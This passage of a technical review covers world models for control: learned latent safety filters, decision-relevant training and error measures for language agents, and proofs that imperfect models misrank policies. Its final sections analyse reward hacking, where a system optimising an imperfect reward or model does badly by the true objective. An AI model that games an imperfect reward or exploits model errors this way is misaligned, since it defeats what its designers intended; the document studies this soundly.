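The same paper compares three existing designs that differ in where they use safety labels. The first uses the labels only to train a classifier on top of an unchanged world model. The second trains the world model with an added loss for predicting the labels. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels alone.

The test environment is a simulated U-shaped maze in which a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block sits at a random place in the maze. It is visible to the camera, but the measurements cover only the ball's position and speed. Touching a wall or the block is a failure. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and all three filters used δ = 0.02 for calibration. The researchers also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe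 in one scene and hazardous in the other.

| | Classifier only | Labels in the world model | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Scene pairs decided correctly | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Goals reached by the planner | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

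Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11 per cent in contact with the block. The separate encoder reduced the two contact rates to 6 and 1 per cent.

All three filters missed about 2 per cent of hazards, as intended, but the classifier-only filter missed 15 per cent of those caused by the block. It still met the overall target because the walls cause most hazards, and the ball's position and speed reveal much about those. A filter can therefore meet a bound on all hazards together while missing a large share of one type.

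The world model in this test already used Toso and colleagues' loss for recovering actions, but its latent state did not encode the block. This is probably because the loss rewards the encoder for keeping information about what actions change, and no push moves the block.

The 2026 comparison is limited to one environment and a single training run for each of the first two designs. The label loss had the same weight throughout, and a larger weight might have made the second design work better. The number of refusals also depends on how easily a classifier can use the information it receives. When given the full true state, including the block's position, the same classifier refused 26 per cent of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. With a permitted miss rate of 0.2, the three designs refused almost equal shares of safe actions.

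### Carrying a certificate over to the real system

Control engineers often want a stronger guarantee that the system will never leave a safe region. They use a barrier function φ, which is positive inside the region and zero on its boundary. The controller ensures that φ never falls faster than αφ per unit of time, where α is a positive constant, so the permitted rate of decline shrinks to zero at the boundary. If φ is a function of the latent state, the guarantee applies at first only to the latent model.

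Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out how much of it carries over to the real system. Let γ be the largest difference between the true and predicted rates of change of the latent state, and let L be the steepest slope of φ. Along the true system's path,

dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ

When φ falls to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero and φ cannot fall further, so the real system stays where φ ≥ −Lγ/α. With L = 0.5, γ = 1 and α = 4, the margin is 0.125. The theorem also requires that no unsafe state shares a latent value with this region. If every latent value also represents some unsafe state, the theorem cannot certify anything.

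Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, replaced that requirement with a second margin. Let h(x) measure the true safety of a state x, with negative values for unsafe states, and choose one reference state on each fiber. The fiber defect D(z) is the most by which h can fall below its reference value among the reachable states on the fiber. If φ(z) is never higher than h at the reference state, then

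h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D_max)

where D_max is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. To guarantee that h is never negative, the designer has to move the filter's boundary inwards by both margins and check that the controller can still hold it.

Their worked example has a visible coordinate x₁, which stays at 0.5, and a hidden coordinate x₂, which starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and changes at the rate x₁ − ax₂. The true safety function is 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, but the latent barrier is 1 − x₁ because the encoder keeps only x₁. The latent model is exact, so γ = 0.

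| a | Upper limit of x₂ | Latent barrier | Lower limit of true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | none | 0.5 | none |

For a ≤ 0, no function of the latent state can certify safety. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian also construct a safe run and an unsafe run with identical latent states and actions throughout, so no monitor that relies only on these can tell the runs apart. A cautious certificate can still exist with an unstable hidden coordinate if the coordinate's effect on safety levels off as it grows, because the defect is then finite. For linear systems, under some technical conditions, a certificate can carry over if and only if every hidden mode either dies out or has no effect on safety.

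They then estimated both margins for 60 learned cart-pole encoders, where safety meant keeping the cart on its track. Half of the encoders had an extra loss that made the cart's position readable from the latent state. The estimated bound would certify safety in some region for 29 of these 30 encoders, but for none of the 29 usable encoders without the extra loss. Model error did not predict this result, since it was larger on average with the extra loss (1.29 against 0.96). The median estimated defect was smaller with the extra loss (0.03 against 0.80).

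In operation, 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the extra loss mainly affected what a designer could guarantee. The estimates come from samples of the true state, so a designer can use them to help choose an encoder but not to certify it.

### Responding to errors in the model

The latent dynamics may also be wrong, especially where training data are scarce. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data hardly ever showed a simulated car entering a forbidden area. In the model's predictions of the car driving in, the car jumped to a safe place, so the filter detected no danger.

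UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. It adds this disagreement to the latent state and treats any transition where it exceeds a threshold as a failure. The safety value function then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but does not bound how many dangerous unfamiliar transitions the filter misses.

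In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three, the robot failed 41 per cent of the time without a filter, 30 per cent with the original latent filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. The share of attempts that ended with neither success nor failure rose from 1 to 8 per cent. UNISafe intervened on 38 per cent of steps, compared with 7 per cent for the original filter.

Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated car in a slippery area, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder produces from the next observation. It uses the lowest safety value within a ball around each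 new prediction. Adaptive conformal inference sets the ball's radius, up to a fixed maximum. The radius tends to grow after a prediction error exceeds it and to shrink otherwise.

In simulated manipulation with deliberately mismatched models, this filter failed much less often than the original latent filter. UNISafe failed least often, but it frequently stopped the robot from finishing the task. The researchers also ran 480 trials with a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative.

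Cao and Bansal's coverage guarantee is fairly loose. For a 100-step episode with the simulation settings, it ensures with probability at least 0.95 that the prediction error exceeds the radius on at most 47 per cent of steps. The guarantee holds if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, but the filter's recovery actions can break this condition. Cao and Bansal do not claim a formal guarantee of safety, and their filter can react to an error only after it has appeared.

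Neither filter solves the problem of a variable missing from the latent state. In the example with the hidden coordinate, the latent prediction error is zero while the true state becomes unsafe. In the maze, a latent state that omits the block could give accurate predictions until the ball hits the block.

### Constraints chosen at run time

The filters so far learn before use what counts as a failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify this later with an image of a situation to avoid. The filter encodes the image and treats latent states too similar to that encoding as failures. During training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the constraint, so one safety value function learns to handle many constraints.

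Similarity in the original latent space did not reliably show how close the robot was to the situation in the constraint image. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a projector, a small network that maps latent states to codes whose similarity reflects the distance between objects. In tests on a simulated car with 50 constraint images, the filter classified 48 per cent of unsafe states as safe without the projector and 8 per cent with it. The lower rate was about the same as that of a filter trained the same way for a single fixed constraint.

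The projected codes measured similarity well but were poor inputs for planning ahead. The car stayed safe in 50 per cent of runs when the safety value function received only these codes, compared with 92 per cent when it received the original latent states. The projector had learned to compare positions and had dropped the car's heading, which the filter needs to predict where the car will go.

On a real robot arm sweeping small objects across a table, the filter also handled a forbidden region between two others. Separate filters trained for those two regions did not recognise it. Conformal calibration let the user choose how closely the objects could approach the forbidden position, but its guarantee covers only the similarity score, not the safety value function, which has its own errors.

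The method assumes that the constraint image resembles images from the world model's training data. The projector also needs detailed labels, which were positions in these experiments. A constraint on temperature would need different labels and would work only if the latent state contained enough information about temperature.

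## Decision-relevant training and testing of visual and language world models

Agents built on large language models also receive observations that contain far more than the task requires. An online shopping agent, for example, receives a page of prices, delivery terms, reviews and advertising after every click. The reward for a successful purchase comes only at the end and gives little information about individual steps. Some designers therefore add a second loss that trains the agent to predict the text its actions will produce. Two methods from 2026 replace prediction of the full next observation with targets chosen for their relevance to the agent's decisions.

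### Choosing what a language agent predicts

Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, train the agent to predict only the parts of an observation that support its next response. Their method, Decision-Guided Selective World Modeling, works as follows:

1. Split the observation into units, such as sentences or product cards.
2. Show the agent one unit in place of the whole observation, and compute the average log-probability per token (word fragment) of the response it actually gave next.
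3. Keep the units that score more than half a standard deviation above the mean for that observation.
4. Train the agent to predict the kept text z from the history h and the action a.

The full loss is

L = L_RL − 0.02 × Σ w log p(z | h, a) / Σ |z|

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss and |z| is the number of tokens in z. The weight w is 1 − q, where q is the agent's typical probability for each token of z. Text that the agent already predicts with probability 0.9 per token therefore gets a weight of only 0.1. The agent still reads the whole observation when it acts.

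The main comparison is with ECHO, which trains the agent to predict the complete observation. The table gives success rates as percentages for agents with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Multi-hop questions require facts from more than one document.

| Task | Agent | Reward only | Full observation | Selected parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop questions | 1.7B | 44.6 | 44.3 | 45.8 |
| Multi-hop questions | 1.7B | 18.9 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
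| Online shopping | 1.7B | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Single-hop questions | 8B | 45.9 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| Multi-hop questions | 8B | 35.8 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| Online shopping | 8B | 43.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |

Selection gave the best result in every row, but some of the gains are small and the table's source does not report variation between training runs. On multi-hop questions, the smaller agent scored 20.3 with the weights alone and 21.7 with selection alone.

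A weakness of the selection score is that it measures support for whatever the agent did next, right or wrong. A sentence that argues against the response makes that response less probable, so the method tends to drop the sentence. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that the score captures correlation, not causation.

In one example, the agent has to buy a perfume gift set for under $80. The method kept 8 of the 64 blocks on the product page, including the price and the contents of the set, but dropped the ingredient details, which a shopper with an allergy would need. The agent could still read those details on the page, but it would not have been trained to predict them. Five of the seven question sets came from outside the training data, but the goal was always a correct answer, and the shopping tasks were of the same kind as in training. The results therefore do not show whether the training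 transfers to a new constraint such as an allergy.

Selection can keep only what the next observation contains, and some useful facts never appear there. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent can heat a cup with a closed microwave while still holding the cup. The observation after heating reports only that the agent heated it. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, build training targets that state such rules. They call the method Agent-Authored World Modeling:

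1. Before acting, the agent writes down three rules it believes and three open questions whose answers could change its next action.
2. For each of these six statements, a search retrieves three recorded transitions from other episodes.
3. A larger language model reads these records and the results of several actions from the current state. It corrects the beliefs, answers the questions where it can, and writes a short paragraph about the relevant dynamics.
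4. The agent trains to produce that paragraph y from its current context o, by minimising −Σ log p(y | o).

The agent then imitates 32 successful episodes and goes on to reinforcement learning. The final success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | Agent | No world modeling | Next observation | Agent-authored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | 74.0 | 76.8 | 83.1 |
| ALFWorld | 7B | 84.6 | 86.7 | 90.1 |
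| Online shopping | 1.5B | 59.4 | 67.2 | 73.4 |
| Online shopping | 7B | 70.6 | 73.2 | 76.6 |

The advantage over next-observation prediction persisted when both methods used the same number of target tokens, so it does not come from more training text. The agent's own statements contributed to it. Removing them lowered the smaller agent's ALFWorld success from 24.7 to 18.0 per cent in a test before reinforcement learning. But the gain over no world modeling depends partly on the imitation stage. Without that stage, ALFWorld success after reinforcement learning was 70.6 per cent with agent-authored targets, 71.6 per cent with no world modeling, and 13.2 per cent with next-observation training.

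Human raters checked 40 example paragraphs and found that the evidence supported the claims in 70 per cent of them.

This training does not produce a transition model in the strict sense, because the target does not depend on a chosen action. The agent learns to describe rules, which cannot be used to compute the probability of a particular accident. Coverage also depends on the questions the agent asks, and it has little reason to ask about a hazard its task never mentions. Cai and colleagues found no test goal with the same wording as a training goal, but training and testing used the same environments and types of task. They did not test a new constraint, so their results also do not show whether the training transfers.

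### Leaving value to a separate critic

Full next-observation prediction did poorly in some of these comparisons, but it can work well if another component evaluates the predictions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, train a separate world model with the ordinary loss over every token of the next observation. They combine it with the critic of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The critic is a network that estimates value, which here is the agent's probability of success because the only reward is 1 for completing the task.

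At each state, the agent proposes four actions and executes the first. For each distinct proposal a, the world model predicts the next observation, and the critic values the resulting state:

q(a) = V(predicted state after a)

Training makes the proposal with the highest q more likely and the others less likely. The average q over the four proposals is an extra target for the critic's estimate of the current state's value. After training, the agent acts without the world model or the critic.

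The critic's comparisons can be wrong, so the method checks them against real outcomes. It starts three branches at random steps of each main training episode. In each branch, it tries a different action if the agent proposes one, then plays on to the end. If the preferred actions did not lead to more success in recent branches, the comparisons get little or no weight. The method sets this weight separately for small, medium and large differences in q. Late in training on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, large differences correctly identified the better action in 84 per cent of the pairs with different outcomes, while the accuracy of smaller differences was close to chance.

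| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a similar amount of real interaction | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| PPO with next-observation prediction added to the policy | 85.4 | 35.6 |
| Branching episodes, without valued predictions | 78.5 | 40.8 |
| Valued predictions from a world model that is never updated | 76.3 | 38.7 |
| Full method | 87.5 | 52.9 |

Branching alone accounts for much of the gain on ALFWorld, where several other refinements of PPO did about as well as the full method. The methods differed more clearly on ScienceWorld, where adding next-observation prediction to the policy did not help, but using a separate model's predictions to compare actions did. The results in the second and fourth rows come from single runs. The full method needed 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours per training iteration as PPO.

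These success rates are not comparable with those of Cai and colleagues, who used different language models and allowed more steps per task. The two sets of results are compatible, because predicting everything may interfere with a policy's choice of actions, while a separate model can predict everything and the critic can then select the changes that matter.

Keeping value out of the model's loss may help with safety, because a designer could train a second critic on accidents and apply it to the same predictions without refitting the model. Gao and colleagues did not try this. Their ALFWorld tests included unfamiliar rooms but always rewarded task success, so the results do not show whether the model would transfer to a new goal or constraint. In a preliminary ALFWorld test, the world model exactly predicted 99.7 per cent of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen,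 but 26 per cent of those that revealed new objects. An accident critic would therefore get its least reliable input about hazards the agent had not yet found.

### Measuring the errors that affect decisions

Task success does not identify the errors a model makes. *Not All Errors Matter* proposes a measure called decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE). For a prediction that runs H steps ahead, it is the average over many starting states of

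(1/H) Σ_t Σ_j w_j (ŝ_{t,j} − s_{t,j})²

where s_{t,j} is the true value of state variable j at step t and ŝ_{t,j} is the predicted value. The weight w_j is the average change in the optimal value when variable j alone changes, scaled so that the weights sum to 1. Giving every variable the same weight turns the formula into the total prediction error.

The test environment was a small grid in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. Six of its twelve state variables affect the optimal plan, and the other six are distractions, such as a coloured light. The researchers took the true transition rule and added noise to chosen variables, which let them compare models with almost equal total error:

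| Noise | Total error | DRPE | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant variables only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |

Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.84 for DRPE and −0.25 for total error. Part of this gap results from the experimental setup, because 48 of the models were noisy versions of the truth and the planner used only the relevant variables.

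The other seven were neural networks, and neither measure ranked them reliably. Planning with the network that had the lowest DRPE reached the goal 4 per cent of the time, because leaving the irrelevant variables out of its loss let its longer predictions drift. The training data for a separate network rarely showed the agent picking up the key, so the network never learned the effect of doing so. Planning with it always failed, although its average error was small on every variable.

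DRPE also requires knowing which variables matter. When the weights were estimated from data, about 40 per cent of the total weight went to irrelevant variables, and the resulting measure was no better than total error.

The same study tested a new goal and a new constraint. In the new task, the coloured light determines which of two squares is the goal, and the other square is a hazard that ends the episode with a penalty. A model with noise on the light succeeded 97 per cent of the time in the original task, where its DRPE was zero. In the new task its success fell to 82 per cent, and most of the failures ended in the hazard. A model with similar noise on a variable irrelevant to both tasks stayed at 97 per cent, even though its total error was slightly higher. The planner was given the new rewards, so the failures came from the model. These models were artificial, however, and a network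 trained only for the original task might represent the light better or worse.

Visual world models rarely have named variables to weight. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) instead measure how errors affect the comparison between plans. Their planner receives an image of the goal and predicts the latent state that each candidate plan would reach. It then picks the plan whose predicted state has the smallest squared distance to the encoded goal.

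An error that adds the same amount to every cost cannot change the choice. Neither can one that multiplies every cost by the same positive number. Lu and colleagues therefore remove both before measuring what is left. Let c_k be the cost of plan k computed from its true outcome, and ĉ_k the cost the model predicts. The decision-relevant residual is

DRR = min over a > 0 and b of max_k |aĉ_k + b − c_k|

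If the model picks plan j and the best plan is k, then aĉ_j + b ≤ aĉ_k + b. Each of these numbers is within DRR of the true cost, so

c_j ≤ aĉ_j + b + DRR ≤ aĉ_k + b + DRR ≤ c_k + 2 DRR

Suppose three plans have true costs of 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0. A model that predicts 6.0, 6.2 and 8.0 overestimates each cost by 5, but its DRR is zero and it picks the best plan. A model that predicts 1.2, 1.1 and 3.0 is much more accurate but picks the second plan. Its DRR is about 0.15, so the bound on the loss is 0.3, and the actual loss is 0.2.

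To test the measure, Lu and colleagues gave two types of visual model further training in three ways, on tasks such as pushing a block and moving a cube, for a total of 18 combinations. For each test state, they fixed 128 candidate plans and ran them all in the simulator, so that every model chose from the same plans with known outcomes. The extra training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations but improved the choice of plan by very different amounts. A normalised version of the DRR, measured on separate development scenes, predicted these improvements with a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for prediction error.

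Squared prediction error fell by 23 per cent in two of the combinations. For block pushing, the DRR fell by 19 per cent, and training closed 57 per cent of the gap between the original model's choices and choices made with the true outcomes. For the cube, the DRR fell by 3 per cent, and training closed 8 per cent of the gap.

The same paper uses this result to choose better plans with existing models. Decision-aligned selection puts the costs from three separately trained networks on a common scale. It then picks the plan with the lowest total of average cost and a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In one block-pushing test, success rose from 89.6 per cent with a single network to 92.0 per cent. Searching three times as many plans with a single network gave 89.3 per cent. But across nine comparisons specified in advance, the average gain was only half a percentage point. Networks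 trained in the same way shared most of their errors, and averaging cannot remove shared errors.

The test scenes were new, but the tasks were the ones used in training and no test added a constraint, so this study did not test transfer to new tasks or constraints either. The DRR also depends on the cost function. If a designer added a penalty for passing close to a fragile object, the ranking of plans could change and the designer would have to measure the DRR again. The bound covers only distance in the latent space, and the latent space may omit the fragile object, as it omitted the block in the maze used to test safety filters.

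### Declaring what a model is for

Since these measures depend on the task, a single score for a world model has no clear meaning. Yu and colleagues propose that every evaluation begin with a declaration, which they call a decision contract. It names the policies, values and outcomes for which the developers claim fidelity, along with the tasks, the available actions and the planning horizon. It also gives the intended use, such as planning, comparing policies or safety testing. For the crate robot, a declaration might read:

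| Field | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Task | Carrying a stack of crates across the warehouse |
| Policies | The careful policy and always driving fast |
| Actions | Fast or slow, commanded directly |
| Horizon | 50 steps |
| Use | Choosing between the two policies |
| Value | Discounted metres travelled |
| Outcomes | Metres travelled |

This declaration does not cover drops. If the developer added drops to the declared outcomes, they would have to test them. To do so, they would start the robot and the model from the same situation, give both the same actions, and compare the declared outcomes. DRPE makes this type of comparison, using the relevant state variables as the outcomes.

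The proposal also covers policies that a planner finds by searching inside the model, because the search tends to select policies whose value the model overestimates. The exploitability gap is such a policy's value in the model minus its true value. Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty papers on world models for control and found essentially none that reported this gap. They also recommend never letting good video quality make up for wrong predictions about actions or outcomes.

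The cited work is a position paper, so it provides no evidence on transfer. It recommends keeping some tasks and types of policy hidden until the final evaluation, which would test goals absent from training. The hidden tasks would reveal a problem with drops only if drops counted as an outcome in at least one of them.

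## When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

A developer who uses a model only to choose between policies can tolerate wrong values, provided the better policy still comes out ahead. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore judge a model by the order in which it ranks policies. Let J(π) be a policy's true value, averaged over the starting states, and Ĵ(π) the same average computed in the model. The model is exploitable, for a given reward and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

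J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Such a pair is an inversion. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie on either side does not count.

The crate robot's limited model that represents the warning lamp and ignores speed contains an inversion. From a steady load, the values are:

| Policy | Environment | Lamp model |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Always fast | 14.6 | 18.1 |

Maximum likelihood chose this model over one that ranks the two policies correctly because this model had a lower average prediction error. Conversely, a model that undervalues every policy by 5 has a large error but still ranks them all in the right order.

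Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues give examples with three states and a discount of 0.9, in which the policies differ in a single action probability. The size of an inversion here is the smaller of the two value gaps, and the maximum value is 10. One model misplaces up to 81 per cent of the next-state probability, and its largest inversion is 0.66. Another misplaces at most 64 per cent but has an inversion of 4.35.

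### Why large policy sets contain inversions

Two kinds of model have no inversions: trivial models, which give every policy the same value, and equivalent models, which rank every pair of policies as the environment does, including ties. Equivalence in this sense is weaker than value equivalence, because only the order has to match. Can any other model avoid inversions?

If the set contains all non-stationary policies, whose choices can depend on more than the current state, the answer is no. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) had used the same argument for reward functions. Suppose there are no inversions. Then some policy is best in both the model and the environment, and some policy is worst in both. We can mix these two by tossing a biased coin at the start and following the chosen policy throughout. As the chance of choosing the best policy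 rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's value rises linearly from the lowest to the highest in both the model and the environment.

If any other policy matches a 60 per cent mixture in the environment but an 80 per cent mixture in the model, then a 70 per cent mixture is better than that policy in the environment and worse in the model, which is an inversion. To avoid inversions, every policy must match the same mixture in both, which makes the model equivalent.

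The mixed policy has to remember the result of the coin toss, or infer it from its past actions. The 2026 paper defines non-stationary policies as depending only on the state and the time step, which is too narrow for this proof. Skalse and colleagues let them depend on the whole history, which makes the proof work.

Mixing policies does not work for stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. In a corridor, mixing "always left" with "always right" means picking a direction once and keeping to it, whereas a stationary policy with the same probabilities picks again at every step.

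For stationary policies, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues use gradients instead. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. For the crate robot, let p be the probability of driving fast with a steady load and q the probability of driving slowly with a wobbling one. From a steady start,

J = [1 + p + 0.09p(2 − q)] / [0.1 + 0.09p(0.55 − 0.36q)]

The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to p and q raises J fastest, and Ĵ has its own gradient. There are two cases:

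- If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, then some small change raises J and lowers Ĵ. A step forwards and a step backwards along that direction give two policies that form an inversion.
- If the gradients point in the same direction throughout a region, then moving along a contour of J also leaves Ĵ unchanged. Ĵ is therefore an increasing function of J in that region. Because both are ratios of polynomials, this relation extends to all stationary policies, and the model is equivalent.

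The argument uses small changes to a policy's probabilities in every direction, so it applies to any policy set that contains an open set, meaning some policy and all policies sufficiently close to it. On every such set, a model that is neither trivial nor equivalent has an inversion. Discarding bad policies does not rule out inversions, because the set of all policies whose values are within some positive distance of the optimal value still contains an open set. The set of policies that take one action in each state with probability at least 0.99 also contains one.

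The altered crate model, in which slow driving never drops a wobbling load, illustrates the result. From a steady start, it gives all four deterministic policies exactly the right value. It still misranks these two randomised policies:

| Policy | Environment | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast when steady, coin toss when wobbling | 16.0 | 15.3 |
| Fast on 70% of steady steps, slow when wobbling | 15.7 | 15.9 |

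### Reward hacking and finite policy sets

Reward hacking occurs when a program optimises an imperfect reward and does badly by the true one. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a household robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but its reward counts only the attic. It then prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no two choices of rooms are ranked in opposite orders, even though the kitchen earns nothing.

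Skalse and colleagues had already proved the open-set result for rewards. The gradient argument applies to both rewards and transition models because it depends only on the two value functions, not on which of these made them differ.

The two problems differ when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, there is another reward that is nontrivial, not equivalent to the true reward, and still unhackable. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts (the discounted time each policy spends on every state and action) do not all lie on one line. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative and stops when two policies first tie, before the order of any pair has reversed.

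A transition model cannot follow the same path, because its probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so it has no negative, and because values do not depend linearly on those probabilities. The counterexample in the 2026 paper has two states and three policies. One policy earns a reward of 1 on every step, another earns nothing, and the third earns 1 only in the first state. The process starts in either state with equal probability, so the third policy's value always lies strictly between the other two. Every transition model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, so every model for this set is either trivial or equivalent.

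The counterexample rules out a general guarantee that a simplified but harmless model exists. This is a weaker result than the paper's remark that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets" may suggest, since the counterexample contains no exploitation. Models can differ in whether they have an inversion on the same finite set. Among the four deterministic crate policies, the lamp model has one and the altered model has none. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues leave open which tasks and finite sets allow a guarantee.

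They also prove that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. Given an inversion, they construct a false reward from the difference between the two policies' visit counts. In the true environment, the policy that the model wrongly ranked higher gets more of this reward. In the example comparing the careful policy with the one that always drives fast, the false reward is highest for time spent with the crates on the floor. The result is less informative than it sounds, because the construction doesn't use the model's ranking and works for any two policies with different true values.

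The converse is false, because some cases of reward hacking cannot be reproduced by an error in the transition model. Suppose the true reward and a false reward both depend only on the action taken, and the true reward is higher for action 1 while the false reward is higher for action 2. The two rewards then rank the policies "always action 1" and "always action 2" in opposite orders, which is reward hacking. But the values of these policies do not depend on where the actions lead, so no error in the transition model can reverse their order.

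### Tolerance and the safe horizon

Many inversions are too small to matter. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues therefore call a model ε-exploitable only if some pair of policies satisfies

J(π) − J(π′) > ε and Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) > ε

Always driving fast scores 0.75 higher than the careful policy under the lamp model, but 3.3 lower in the environment. This pair of policies counts as an inversion for any tolerance below 0.75.

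With a positive tolerance, the simulation lemma gives a guarantee. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of next-state probability that the model misplaces. The tight form of the lemma that Lobel and Parr proved limits the error in any policy's value to

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

Adding the two inequalities in the definition and rearranging gives

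[J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)] > 2ε

Each bracket is at most B, so an ε-inversion requires B > ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon, the longest horizon at which the lemma excludes ε-inversions for every set of policies:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the model misplaces at most 1 per cent of the probability and the tolerance is 1, then H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11, or a discount factor of about 0.91. A simpler but stricter rule, h < √(ε/δ), gives 10.

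The correct ranking is not guaranteed at any longer horizon. For example, suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step and has two actions. The first always stays there, and the second moves to a permanent state of zero reward with probability 0.01. The model confuses the two actions. At a horizon of 11, always choosing the first action is worth 11 and always choosing the second is worth 10, but the model reverses these values. The true gap and the model's gap are both exactly 1, and both exceed 1 at any longer horizon.

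For most models, the bound is much larger than the actual inversion. The lamp model misplaces up to 36 per cent of the probability, and the crate robot's rewards range from 0 to 2, so the lemma's bound at a horizon of 10 is about 15. The actual inversion between the careful and fast policies is 0.75. In the three-state examples, the bounds are 8.8 and 8.5, and the actual inversions are 0.66 and 4.35.

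### Models fitted to values

A value-fitted model may misplace most of the probability in some states, so its safe horizon is usually very short. Its protection against inversions must come from accurate values. If the model is properly value equivalent for all policies, J and Ĵ are equal for every policy under the fitted reward, so no pair is out of order. The theorem does not apply to this model because it is equivalent. The protection can fail when the fit is only approximate, when the ranking includes policies left out of training, or when the reward differs from the fitted one.

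An approximate fit is the least worrying of these if the errors are small for every policy. If every value in the model is within e of the truth, the same addition as before shows that no inversion can exceed e, and that the model correctly orders any two policies whose true values differ by more than 2e. The theorem still implies that a slightly wrong model almost always has inversions, but they occur only between policies whose true values differ by at most 2e.

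That argument fails for policies outside the fitted set. A model with correct values for all deterministic policies ensures an optimal plan, but it can still rank randomised policies in the wrong order. In an example from Grimm and colleagues, a randomised policy can move back and forth between two states, which no deterministic policy can do, and the model gets the value of that policy wrong. In the altered crate model, an error of this kind reverses the order of two policies. Neither is the best policy, so planning is unaffected, but an operator who compared only those two would choose the worse one. In MuZero, as He and colleagues found, value errors grow for unfamiliar policies, so a small error for the current policy does not rule out inversions among other policies.

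A change of reward can reverse the order even when both fitted values are exact. Compare the careful policy with one that drives fast on only a tenth of steady steps but always drives fast when the load wobbles. With a discount of 0.9 and a steady start, the altered model gives:

| Policy | Metres, environment | Metres, model | Drop probability, environment | Drop probability, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
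| Careful | 17.8 | 17.8 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Mostly slow, fast when wobbling | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The model predicts both policies' values for distance exactly, so it ranks them correctly, but it ranks them in the wrong order for safety. Anyone using it to find the safer policy would pick the one that drops the crates twice as often.

The definition also misses a common kind of failure. If the reward is based on injuries, the model in which crates never land on anybody's foot is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. It therefore has no inversions and counts as unexploitable. But it is useless for choosing the safer policy, and a planner that breaks ties by speed may choose the most dangerous one.

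### How often inversions matter in practice

The theorem proves only that an inversion exists. The two policies in the gradient argument are almost identical. Their values may differ by a negligible amount, and a planner may never compare them. Skalse and colleagues similarly write that the hackability of rewards is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) explains why a model with large errors often still ranks policies in the right order. A policy's value error depends on the average one-step error along its path, so comparing two policies cancels any error they share. For example, the same constant error in every reward never affects the order.

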